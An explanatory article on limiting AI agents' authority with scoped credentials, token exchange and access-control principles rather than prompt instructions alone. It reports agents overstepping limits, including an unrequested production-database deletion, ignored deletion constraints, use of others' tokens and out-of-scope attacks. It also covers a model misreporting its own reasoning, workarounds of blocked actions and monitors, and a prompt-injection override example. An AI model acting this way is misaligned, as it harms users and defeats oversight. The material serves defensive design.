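# Enforcing an AI agent's authority with credentials rather than instructions alone

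## Instructions, permissions and credentials

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems by calling tools. It can query a database, send a message, edit a file or change a customer's record. An organisation that uses an agent has to decide what the agent may do. It can write the limits into the text that the model reads, or build the surrounding software so that requests beyond the limits fail. The second approach belongs to access control, a field that is decades older than language models and supplies most of the vocabulary below.

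### How an agent acts

A language model only produces output, so other software has to carry out any action. To let a model act, a developer describes a set of tools to it, each with a name and the arguments it takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the loop. The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The application runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and sends the result back with the conversation so far. The model then either requests another tool or finishes. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes, and it receives only a tool's description and result, not the code behind it.

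An organisation can place controls that do not rely on the model between a proposed call and its execution. The program that runs the call must present a credential, which is a token, key or signed object that the receiving service accepts as proof of a permission. The scope of a credential is the set of operations, records and dates that it covers. If the model requests a deletion but the tool's credential covers only reading, a properly built service will refuse the request.

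*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the harness (the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and credentials), the environment the model acts on, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Skill and authority vary independently, so a model that reasons well may have no authority to act, while a weak model can be given very broad credentials.

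### Four kinds of authority

Suppose a company's accounts-payable department uses an agent to process invoices. Each supplier's record in the finance system lists the bank account the company pays. An invoice arrives with a note asking the company to use a new account because the supplier has changed banks. The note may be genuine, or it may come from a fraudster who wants the next payment.

The company gives the agent the rights in the table. These rights and their conditions make up the agent's authority envelope, which is everything it may read, recommend, change and approve.

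| Authority | What the holder can do | The accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See data without altering it | May read invoices and supplier records |
| Recommend | Put a proposal before someone who can decide on it | May propose a new bank account |
| Change | Alter the record | May write the new account, but only after approval |
| Approve | Decide that a proposed action may go ahead | Never |

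Zhu and Cai describe delegated authority as a range from recommendation through reversible action under approval to direct change. This fairly represents how much is at stake at each step, but it could suggest that each right includes the ones before it, which isn't true in an ordinary office. A finance manager may have the right to approve changes to supplier records but not to make them, and a clerk may have the reverse. The supplier can recommend a change, as in the note on the invoice, without having any right to read the record.

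Recommending is technically a write, to a queue of proposals instead of the supplier record. It is easy to leave out of the list because a suggestion changes nothing by itself. If the software offers only "read" and "write", the company may end up giving the agent write access to the record just so it can file a suggestion.

The rights to make a change and to approve it need separate holders more than any other pair. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the general case with a lock that needs two keys. Once different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. An agent with both rights would approve its own proposal on the same evidence that led it to make the proposal, so a forged note that deceived it once would very likely deceive it again.

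In the example, the agent reads version 7 of the supplier record. A record's version is a number, or a digest computed from its contents, that changes whenever the record changes. The finance system is the protected service, meaning the system that holds the record and makes a change final. The commit is the moment when it makes the change final. Hours or days may pass between the agent's reading and the commit because a person has to look at the proposal, and a colleague may edit the record in the meantime.

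An approval is an authorised reviewer's decision that a proposed action may go ahead. It becomes a stale approval if the facts behind it change. A bound approval names the exact action and the version of the record that the reviewer saw. For example, it might allow a specific account number to be entered in a specific supplier's record, which was at version 7 when the reviewer saw it. The finance system can then check that the record is still at version 7 before writing to it. The check and the write have to be atomic, meaning they happen as one indivisible step, or another edit could change the record between them.

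### What instructions and permissions each do well

The company can set the last limit in the table in two ways. It can write "never approve a change of bank details" in the agent's standing prompt. This is an instruction, a written limit that the model reads and may or may not follow. Or it can set up the finance system to reject any such approval from the agent's account. The agent then lacks a permission, which is a right that a system outside the model grants or refuses.

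Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Instructions in the prompt or in a project's guidance file shape what the model tries to do, while the software around the model enforces the permission rules. The software checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking a human, then allow rules. It stops at the first match, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower exception. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a rule that denies only certain uses keeps the tool in place and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. Each such decision is a policy check, in which code outside the model decides whether a proposed tool call may run.

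Instructions can convey purpose and guide judgement in ways that a list of permitted operations cannot. For example, the company might tell its agent to be wary of a bank change that arrives with an urgent invoice, and to ask for confirmation through a contact already on file. But the openness that makes instructions useful also makes them imprecise limits, even when a model obeys them. Zhu and Cai give the example of "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify how much the agent may spend, whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the traveller's identity documents. An agent could follow this request in good faith and still do something its owner would have forbidden. Zhu and Cai want an authorisation layer to translate such requests into named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and required approvals, though they expect people to keep stating their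 intent in ordinary language first.

Given the same credential and policy, a permission check treats a request the same way whether the model making it was careful, mistaken or deceived. But the check enforces only the restrictions somebody thought to specify. If an agent may write a bank account into a supplier's record, that permission alone lets it enter a fraudster's account as well as the supplier's real one.

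Exact rules also take work to write. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for their agents. Three aims recurred: little effort for the user, formally grounded rules, and deterministic enforcement (the same result every time). No system fully achieved all three. Some designs use a second AI model to judge the first one's calls. That puts the decision outside the acting model, but Michael and Roesner class it as nondeterministic and note that adaptive attacks can defeat such guardrails.

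Where a rule is enforced also matters. A Claude Code rule that denies commands beginning with `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing, so Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". If the server that holds the repository refuses the write, both commands fail.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

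Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting stored information, and two of them appear in nearly all later advice on agents. Under least privilege, every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Their main reason is that the rule limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. The accounts-payable agent does not need payroll records, so its credential should not open them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) applies the principle to coding agents task by task. Being assigned to fix a failing test should not give an agent write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software.

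The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A manager's approval that is stored on Monday and used on Thursday is one such remembered result.

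OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance, applies the principle to language models. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that developers put authorisation in the downstream systems, which should validate every request against policy, instead of relying on a model to decide whether an action is allowed. The entry is from OWASP's 2025 list of ten leading risks. OWASP (2026) has since issued a new edition that draws on thousands of real incidents, and excessive agency ranks third in it, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

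A third principle in the 1975 list, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless a rule allows it. If an administrator forgets to grant something, a legitimate request fails and somebody soon complains. If the rules instead list what is forbidden, as a prompt full of "never do this" instructions does, an omission lets a request through, and perhaps nobody notices.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

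A program may need its privileges and still use them to do harm on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept statistics on its own use in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing information. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

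Every check in the story worked as designed. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of the user who ran it, with no way to specify which one to use for each file. He also rejected the obvious fixes. Barring the compiler from writing to the system directory could block legitimate output, and banning the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed.

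The accounts-payable agent is a deputy in the same position. It has the company's authority over supplier records, and it reads requests from people who lack that authority.

A language model is also easier to confuse than a compiler because of prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions in text that it should treat only as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, which developers can close with queries that keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token, or fragment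 of text, from all the text so far. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the flaw.

He advises concentrating on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. He passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under that rule, an agent processing a supplier's invoice could do only what the supplier could, which is propose a change of account.

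### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable credential that names an object and the operation it allows. (In writing about AI, "capability" more often means what a model can do.) Saltzer and Schroeder had described such a credential as a ticket that proves its presenter may access the named object. Tymshare had first tried a new system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler holds a ticket for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing file cannot supply a ticket for it.

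Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain how capabilities differ from the more common access control list, which sits with each object and records who may use it. Under a list, the requester names an object and the system looks up whether the requester has the right to use it. This authority is ambient, meaning that it applies without the program selecting it, so a program can end up using a right granted by one party on an object named by another. A capability combines the name and the right, so a request always carries both. Removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that outsiders cannot confuse, but a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still go wrong.

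For the supplier example, a capability might allow the agent only to replace the bank account on one supplier's record. If an invoice steered the agent towards a different supplier, the capability would not let it change that supplier's record. It would still allow a change based on a forged note about the right supplier, which the human reviewer is there to catch.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) observes that classical capability systems trusted a program to protect its own credentials and to narrow them before passing them on. An agent can't be trusted to do this if a stranger's text can steer its language model, so scope has to be set outside the agent, by the software that coordinates its work and the service that issues credentials. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* likewise recommends that agents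 hold no long-lived secrets, which can leak through logs and other output, and that they obtain a short-lived credential for each operation from a separate service. Under such a design, the accounts-payable agent would have no standing credential for the supplier file and would receive one for a single write only after the reviewer approved it.

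## How reliably agents keep to written limits

Current models follow most of the instructions they receive, but an organisation that relies on written limits needs to know when they don't and what damage can result. In April 2026, one company lost its entire production database after such a failure.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request removed the live database and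 its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

The agent's access made this possible. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that a command-line token with broad permissions let the agent reach across environments. Railway's interface then carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed Railway more than the agent and called for, among other changes, tokens whose scope customers can restrict. If the token had not allowed the agent to delete volumes, the request would have failed regardless of what the agent guessed.

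Crane's post, dated April 25, 2026, places the deletion "yesterday afternoon", so it probably happened on April 24. Accounts differ on how much PocketOS lost. Jacobs says the company permanently lost roughly three months of data, everything since its last usable backup. Computing reports a 30-hour outage and says that Railway recovered the data after two days. Computing's account is probably the later one, since a report written before the recovery would read much like Jacobs's. Before the recovery, Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

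Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published its answer. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A model asked to explain itself writes new text based on the record of the session, and that text can fit the record without describing the computation behind the action. Anthropic found examples of this mismatch in a later model, Claude Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with it, includes a transcript in which the model guesses the answer to a puzzle and then describes to the user an analysis it never performed.

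The agent's account of its motives is less informative than the rule it quoted. The rule prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands", meaning commands to the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. A request to a hosting company to delete a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, although its purpose clearly did.

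### Ambiguous limits and overridden ones

A written limit can fail because its wording is ambiguous, as that rule's was. The model may also override a clear limit to finish its task, read injected text that conflicts with the limit, or lack a fact it needs to apply the limit. These causes can combine. The PocketOS agent, for example, apparently also didn't know what the volume held.

Models tend to resolve ambiguity in favour of completing the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model treats anything not explicitly prohibited as allowed. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. A developer can write that default into a prompt, but the model still has to interpret what the prompt allows.

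Clearer wording doesn't always make an agent keep to a limit. In one of Anthropic's test sessions with Opus 5, the model received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn, and that an earlier approval covered only the action it was given for. The model quoted the reminder in its private reasoning, concluded that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was sufficient authorisation, and deleted 120 jobs without asking the user. Anthropic ran about 3,200 such sessions for each model it compared. Opus 5 was significantly less reckless in its use of tools than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but ignored explicit constraints about as often.

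Two developers have measured how much an added instruction changes behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, describes coding problems that researchers had deliberately made impossible, so that the model could either say so or cheat. They ran the problems first with minimal instructions, then with a paragraph that told the model not to tailor its code to the tests and to report any unreasonable task. OpenAI gave its models simulated office work involving ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval.

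| Test | Model | Failures without the added text | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Office tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The written limits lowered every model's rate of unauthorised actions, but none to zero. In the office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, while Astra's, which was already lower without the limits, fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates for ordinary office work are presumably lower.

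The Opus 4.6 card, which Anthropic published in February 2026, two months before the PocketOS deletion, also describes similar behavior. Anthropic staff who tried the model before its release reported that it sometimes used access tokens it had come across instead of asking for access. In one case it was aware that the token belonged to somebody else.

### Limits that compete with injected text

Models' resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. On a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The 15-attempt success rate was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a larger set of Gray Swan's attacks and reported a 15-attempt success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0%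 against Sol.

These are fixed collections of attacks, and a real attacker can adapt. Anthropic therefore also tested Opus 5 against a program that refines its attacks, with 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. When the model was allowed to reason first, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. An additional safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them cut this to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios.

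### Limits that the model lacks the facts to apply

A company might tell its agent to act only on requests from people authorized to make them. The agent can follow this instruction only if it knows who made each request and what that person is allowed to do. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents have this information and whether they use it well.

A runtime is the program that hosts an agent and connects it to chat channels and tools. The code of four runtimes from the family of the open-source system OpenClaw shows that none of them gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do. OpenClaw checks whether the sender is the owner, but uses the result only to block a few owner-only tools. NemoClaw restricts which chats can reach the agent and otherwise inherits OpenClaw's prompt. SecLawAI passes on a chat number and a first name,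 which it doesn't verify. IronClaw keeps a stable user identifier for its own purposes but drops it before the message reaches the model. OpenClaw's security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator, so the omission is deliberate. But even a personal assistant reads documents that other people wrote, and once a runtime accepts a message, it does nothing to separate the user's instructions from those in a document.

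The benchmark consists of 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. In a typical pair, the user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, and the memo asks for a client's contact list to be sent to a colleague. The two scenarios differ only in who wrote the memo. The agent should send the list if the author is a verified colleague, and refuse if the author is an outsider whose identity the runtime could not verify. Other pairs vary the user's rights instead of the document's author. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

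Siu and colleagues ran ten models in April and May 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The table gives the averages. In the few remaining pairs, the model acted only in the half where it should have refused.

| What the runtime told the model | Both halves right | Acted in both | Acted in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about authority | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Who wrote each document, and whether that is verified | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
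| Which operations the session permits | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

When the runtime supplied nothing, the model received identical inputs for both halves, so the 5.8% is due to chance. Newer models may well do better in the other rows, but not in this one, because no model can tell identical inputs apart.

With both kinds of information, the models refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, and completed 63% of authorised ones, up from 61%. The researchers examined 500 failures to complete authorised requests. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive (HR data, for instance) without mentioning any rule about authority, and in 12% it cited a missing authorisation that the runtime had never reported. Some of the other failures came from the test's limit of five turns. Excluding the runs that hit this limit, the models completed about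 67% of authorised requests.

The averages combine models that erred in opposite directions. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. The researchers also planted false claims of authority in documents, and the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never followed these claims, while DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants of permission.

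Siu and colleagues then calculated that if a check outside the model blocked every unauthorised call, the share of pairs with both halves right would rise only to 63%. Such a check can't make a model take an action that it has wrongly declined, so a company that enforces its limits perfectly still needs a model that recognises what it is allowed to do.

### The case for relying on trained behaviour

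That result is one argument for putting effort into the model itself. Another is that a model with good judgement can avoid harms that no rule mentions. Companies already trust employees in this way, often giving them accounts that permit more than their jobs require. OpenAI says "there is no substitute" for the model's own alignment, which it regards as the main protection in large deployments, though it also runs monitors over its models.

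Recent tests suggest that training can make agents much better at keeping to limits within a few months. OpenAI built one such test after agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised another company's systems. The test used the hardest problems from that evaluation and added tempting targets outside the assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in Astra's training but had not built training exercises to resemble this test, so Astra had apparently learned something more general than how to pass it.

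OpenAI built two more tests after Astra's training was complete, so Astra could not have been trained on them. In the first, each run began just after a second AI model had blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe. Sol tried to get the action through anyway in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the agent ran into a restriction in its environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol tried to work around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that these situations were mostly low-stakes and that it ran them without controls that might have stopped many of the attempts.

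Evidence closer to everyday use supports the same conclusion. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents and had Sol and Astra each produce a new final turn for every task, while another model simulated the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's. Astra was flagged more often than Sol, however, for searching for credentials. Anthropic found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the Opus 5 completions that it monitored internally. The model made these attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, also gives a figure below 0.01% and describes the model as less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit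 constraints.

### Training a model to reason about permissions

General training of this kind teaches a model to respect restrictions as it encounters them. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models more specifically to work through a permission decision before every answer.

Their method attaches permission labels to the user, the available tools and any retrieved documents. The model should act only if the user holds every label the request requires, including those for the question itself, the documents and the tool. Before answering, the model has to list the required labels and the user's labels, then state whether the user has all the required ones. The researchers fine-tuned models on three kinds of examples: users with the right labels, users with valid labels for something else, and users with only a public label. The second kind is the hardest because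 the user looks legitimate.

After training, three small open models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, rejected nearly all unauthorised requests. On a set of phone operations that require tool calls, authorised users got the right result about 95% of the time, within a percentage point of the rate with ordinary fine-tuning. But accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 3 to 10 points.

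The researchers also attacked the models with manipulative prompts about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Users who held the wrong labels succeeded at most 0.27% of the time. Under SudoLM, an earlier method that also relies on permission labels in the prompt, such users succeeded 79% to 100% of the time without any attack. The smallest model was less secure against users with only a public label, who succeeded 6.5% of the time without an attack and up to 9.1% with one.

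In another experiment, Li and colleagues altered individual steps of the written reasoning. Inserting a false finding that the permissions didn't match raised refusals of legitimate requests from 0% to 100%. This is good evidence that the reasoning controls the answer. It also suggests that an attacker who could induce a false finding of a match might gain access.

Ordinary code can check without error whether one set of labels contains another. If a tool already carries a label, as in the phone test, there is little reason to leave the comparison to a model that gets it right only most of the time. Chain-of-Authorization seems more valuable where no outside program can determine which label applies, for example when the restricted information is in the model's training data and software would have to interpret the question to classify it.

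### The same model under a different scope

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also evaluated GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI includes the findings in the system card. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The written scope did not mention the internet. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against simulated targets outside the exercise. After the testers edited the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

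The drop from 12% to 0.4% is a strong reason to write limits carefully. It also shows how much a measured rate depends on the test. In both this evaluation and OpenAI's test with planted targets, Astra faced a cybersecurity problem it could not easily solve and had a chance to act outside its assignment. It did so in none of OpenAI's runs and in 60 of the institute's.

In a subset of runs that were especially likely to go out of scope, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time and still often went ahead, so forgetting the limit doesn't explain the failures. It frequently asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) proceeded after receiving only automated messages, in some cases after recognising them as automated. An agent that asks for approval may therefore act without getting it, unless something other than the agent decides whether a reply counts as approval.

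A substantial caveat to the institute's results is that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in a company's systems. The institute was still investigating this when the card came out. However, in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope, so a model's belief that it is in a test is only limited reassurance.

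### From a low rate to a number of failures

If an agent breaks a limit with probability p on each action, n actions will produce np breaches on average. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.01%, that chance passes 50% after about 6,900 actions, and a million actions would produce about 100 breaches. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 is an upper limit and includes failed attempts, so the number of successful breaches would be lower. At the rate in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra would receive about 630 serious flags per million tasks.

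The rate also depends on which completions are counted. Most completions probably involve no restriction that the model might try to get around, so including them lowers the rate without testing whether the model keeps to limits. If one completion in a thousand ran into a restriction, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that the model tried to get around 10% of the restrictions it met. This may partly explain why monitoring of ordinary work gives rates of hundredths of a percent, while tests that start at a restriction give rates like Astra's 19%.

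Failures also cluster in particular scenarios. In Anthropic's test with the adaptive attacker, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but only 13 had any. The average therefore understates the risk in the weakest scenarios, which are the ones an attacker will look for. Many companies run the same model, so a weakness discovered in one deployment may work in others.

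If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Three hundred runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million. The institute's 2 failures in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 1.4%.

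These calculations assume that future work resembles the test. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it in more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes, and found it more consistently cautious than its predecessor. That finding may have been correct even though the PocketOS agent ran on the same model.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In OpenAI's replay, Astra's reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. This doesn't seem to explain its improvement over Sol, because the difference in serious flags was about as large when OpenAI excluded those runs. However, OpenAI's monitor relied largely on the model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information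 there, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's failures.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent handles 50 requests a week to change a supplier's bank details, and breaks the rule against acting without approval in 0.4% of them, or about ten times a year. With a credential that can write to supplier records, any of those violations could send a payment to a fraudster. If the credential only lets the agent read records and file proposals, the finance system will reject the change and someone can find the attempt in the log.

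## Turning the four kinds of authority into credentials

To enforce the accounts-payable agent's authority envelope, the company has to express each of the four rights in terms the finance system can check.

### Enforcing each right

The right to read needs limits on which records the agent can open, which fields it sees and how much it can retrieve. An agent checking one invoice needs that supplier's name, address and current bank account, but not its tax details or other suppliers' records. A database can enforce the limits on records and fields by giving the agent's account a view that leaves out the other rows and columns. A limit on volume should count records instead of calls, because a single call may return every record. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network security company Cloudflare, Silverlock points out that an agent with a database connection and a route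 to the internet can copy a table to an outside address before controls tuned for people react.

To recommend, the agent needs write access to a queue of proposals and nothing else. The equivalent in software development is a draft branch, a separate copy of the code that the agent can edit while the server blocks its writes to the main code. This separation fails if other software acts on proposals automatically. If the finance system applies any proposal that nobody rejects within two days, or the build system runs the code in every draft branch with production credentials, an agent that was only allowed to recommend changes can also make them.

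A credential for making changes should allow one operation on one record. "Replace the bank account of supplier S-204" is narrower than "edit suppliers", which would also let the agent rename the supplier or extend its credit. If a service offers only broad tokens, as Railway did in the PocketOS case, the company can put its own small service in front that holds the broad token and accepts only the one operation.

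Approving requires a credential that the agent never holds. The finance system should accept approvals only from named reviewers, who sign in with something the agent can't operate, such as a hardware key. If the agent also runs in a reviewer's browser, it could press the approve button in her signed-in session, even if the approval tool is left off its list of tools.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

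The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it a person's login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common but bad pattern. An agent signed in as a clerk has all of her rights, whatever its task. The log attributes its actions to her, so an investigator can't tell which of them made a change. The company also can't block the agent without blocking her.

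NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the user or system that operates it. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies published guidance on agents in May 2026. Enterprise Security Tech reports that this guidance also calls for a distinct identity with tightly scoped privileges. In one scenario in the guidance, a compromised agent approves payments while its actions look legitimate in the audit log.

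An agent can prove its identity cryptographically. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, issues each program a signed identity document and replaces it automatically. The document shows which program is calling, but not whether the model inside it is following its owner's instructions or instructions hidden in an invoice.

A separate identity creates its own risk. If the agent has wide rights and serves the whole department, a trainee could ask it to make a change that she isn't allowed to make. The agent would then be a confused deputy, like the one in Hardy's story.

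### The intersection rule

The remedy is to let the agent do only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. If U is the set of actions the user may take, A is the agent's ceiling (the most that the company lets this agent do for anyone) and T is the scope of the task, the agent's effective authority is

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

Silverlock's design applies this rule when a task starts. The access system permits only what the approved task template, the user's authority and the agent's authority all allow, then applies any further limits set by the data owner. For numerical limits, such as minutes or records, the lowest one applies.

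Suppose a clerk who handles both invoices and payroll asks the agent to check the invoice from supplier S-204.

| Action | Clerk | Agent's ceiling | Task | Agent may do it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read S-204's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read other suppliers' records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read payroll | Yes | No | No | No |
| Propose a new account for S-204 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
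| Write a new account for S-204 | Yes | Yes, once approved | No | No |
| Approve the new account | No | No | No | No |

The agent can't write the new account during this task, even if a reviewer approves its proposal halfway through. In Silverlock's model, broader authority always requires a newly authorised task, so the company would start a second task, "enter the approved account", and compute the intersection again. If a finance manager who may approve changes but not make them started that second task, the agent couldn't write the account because she lacks that right, and it couldn't approve changes because its own ceiling excludes approval.

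Many invoices arrive when nobody is working, so there is no obvious user. Silverlock allows a task to start on a person's standing authority, but the company then has to decide whose authority to use. If it uses the agent's own ceiling instead, U disappears from the formula, leaving one fewer set to correct a badly drawn ceiling. The rule that David C passes on would in effect add a fourth set, the rights of whoever wrote the text the agent is processing.

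### What the token contains

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where an app requests access to someone's calendar, provides most of the mechanism. An authorization server issues an access token. The client, here the harness around the model, sends the token with each request, and the protected service checks it. Tokens usually list OAuth scopes, which are short strings. The scope `suppliers:write`, for example, covers every supplier and every field.

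*RFC 9396*, a 2023 internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a parameter called `authorization_details` that carries a structured description of the permission. Its payment example lists the permitted actions (initiate, check status, cancel), an amount of €123.50, and the payee's name and account number. A company could describe a change to a supplier's bank account in the same form if its finance system can interpret the fields.

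The token also has to identify both the clerk and the agent. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines token exchange, which lets a client hand in one token and receive another, which can be narrower. With delegation, the new token keeps the clerk as its subject and adds an `act` claim (a claim is a named entry in a token) that identifies the agent as the current actor. With impersonation, the new token has no `act` claim, so nobody can distinguish it from one that the user obtained herself, as Token Protocol Explorer's *token exchange impersonation* illustrates. This brings back the problem of the borrowed login.

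For the task in the table above, the agent's token might contain these claims:

| Claim | Example value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's authorization server | Identifies the issuer |
| `sub` | The clerk | Identifies the user for whom the agent acts |
| `act` | The accounts-payable agent | Identifies the program making the request |
| `aud` | The finance system | Limits the token to one service |
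| `authorization_details` | Read this invoice; read S-204's name, address and bank account; file one proposal for S-204 | Sets out the permitted actions |
| `iat`, `exp` | 09:00, 09:10 | Give the times of issue and expiry |
| `jti` | A unique number | Allows revocation and links the token to log entries |
| `cnf` | A fingerprint of the harness's key | Ties the token to its holder |

The authorization server signs the claims, so altering any of them invalidates the signature. The finance system can verify the signature with the server's public key, then check the request against the audience, expiry time and permitted actions.

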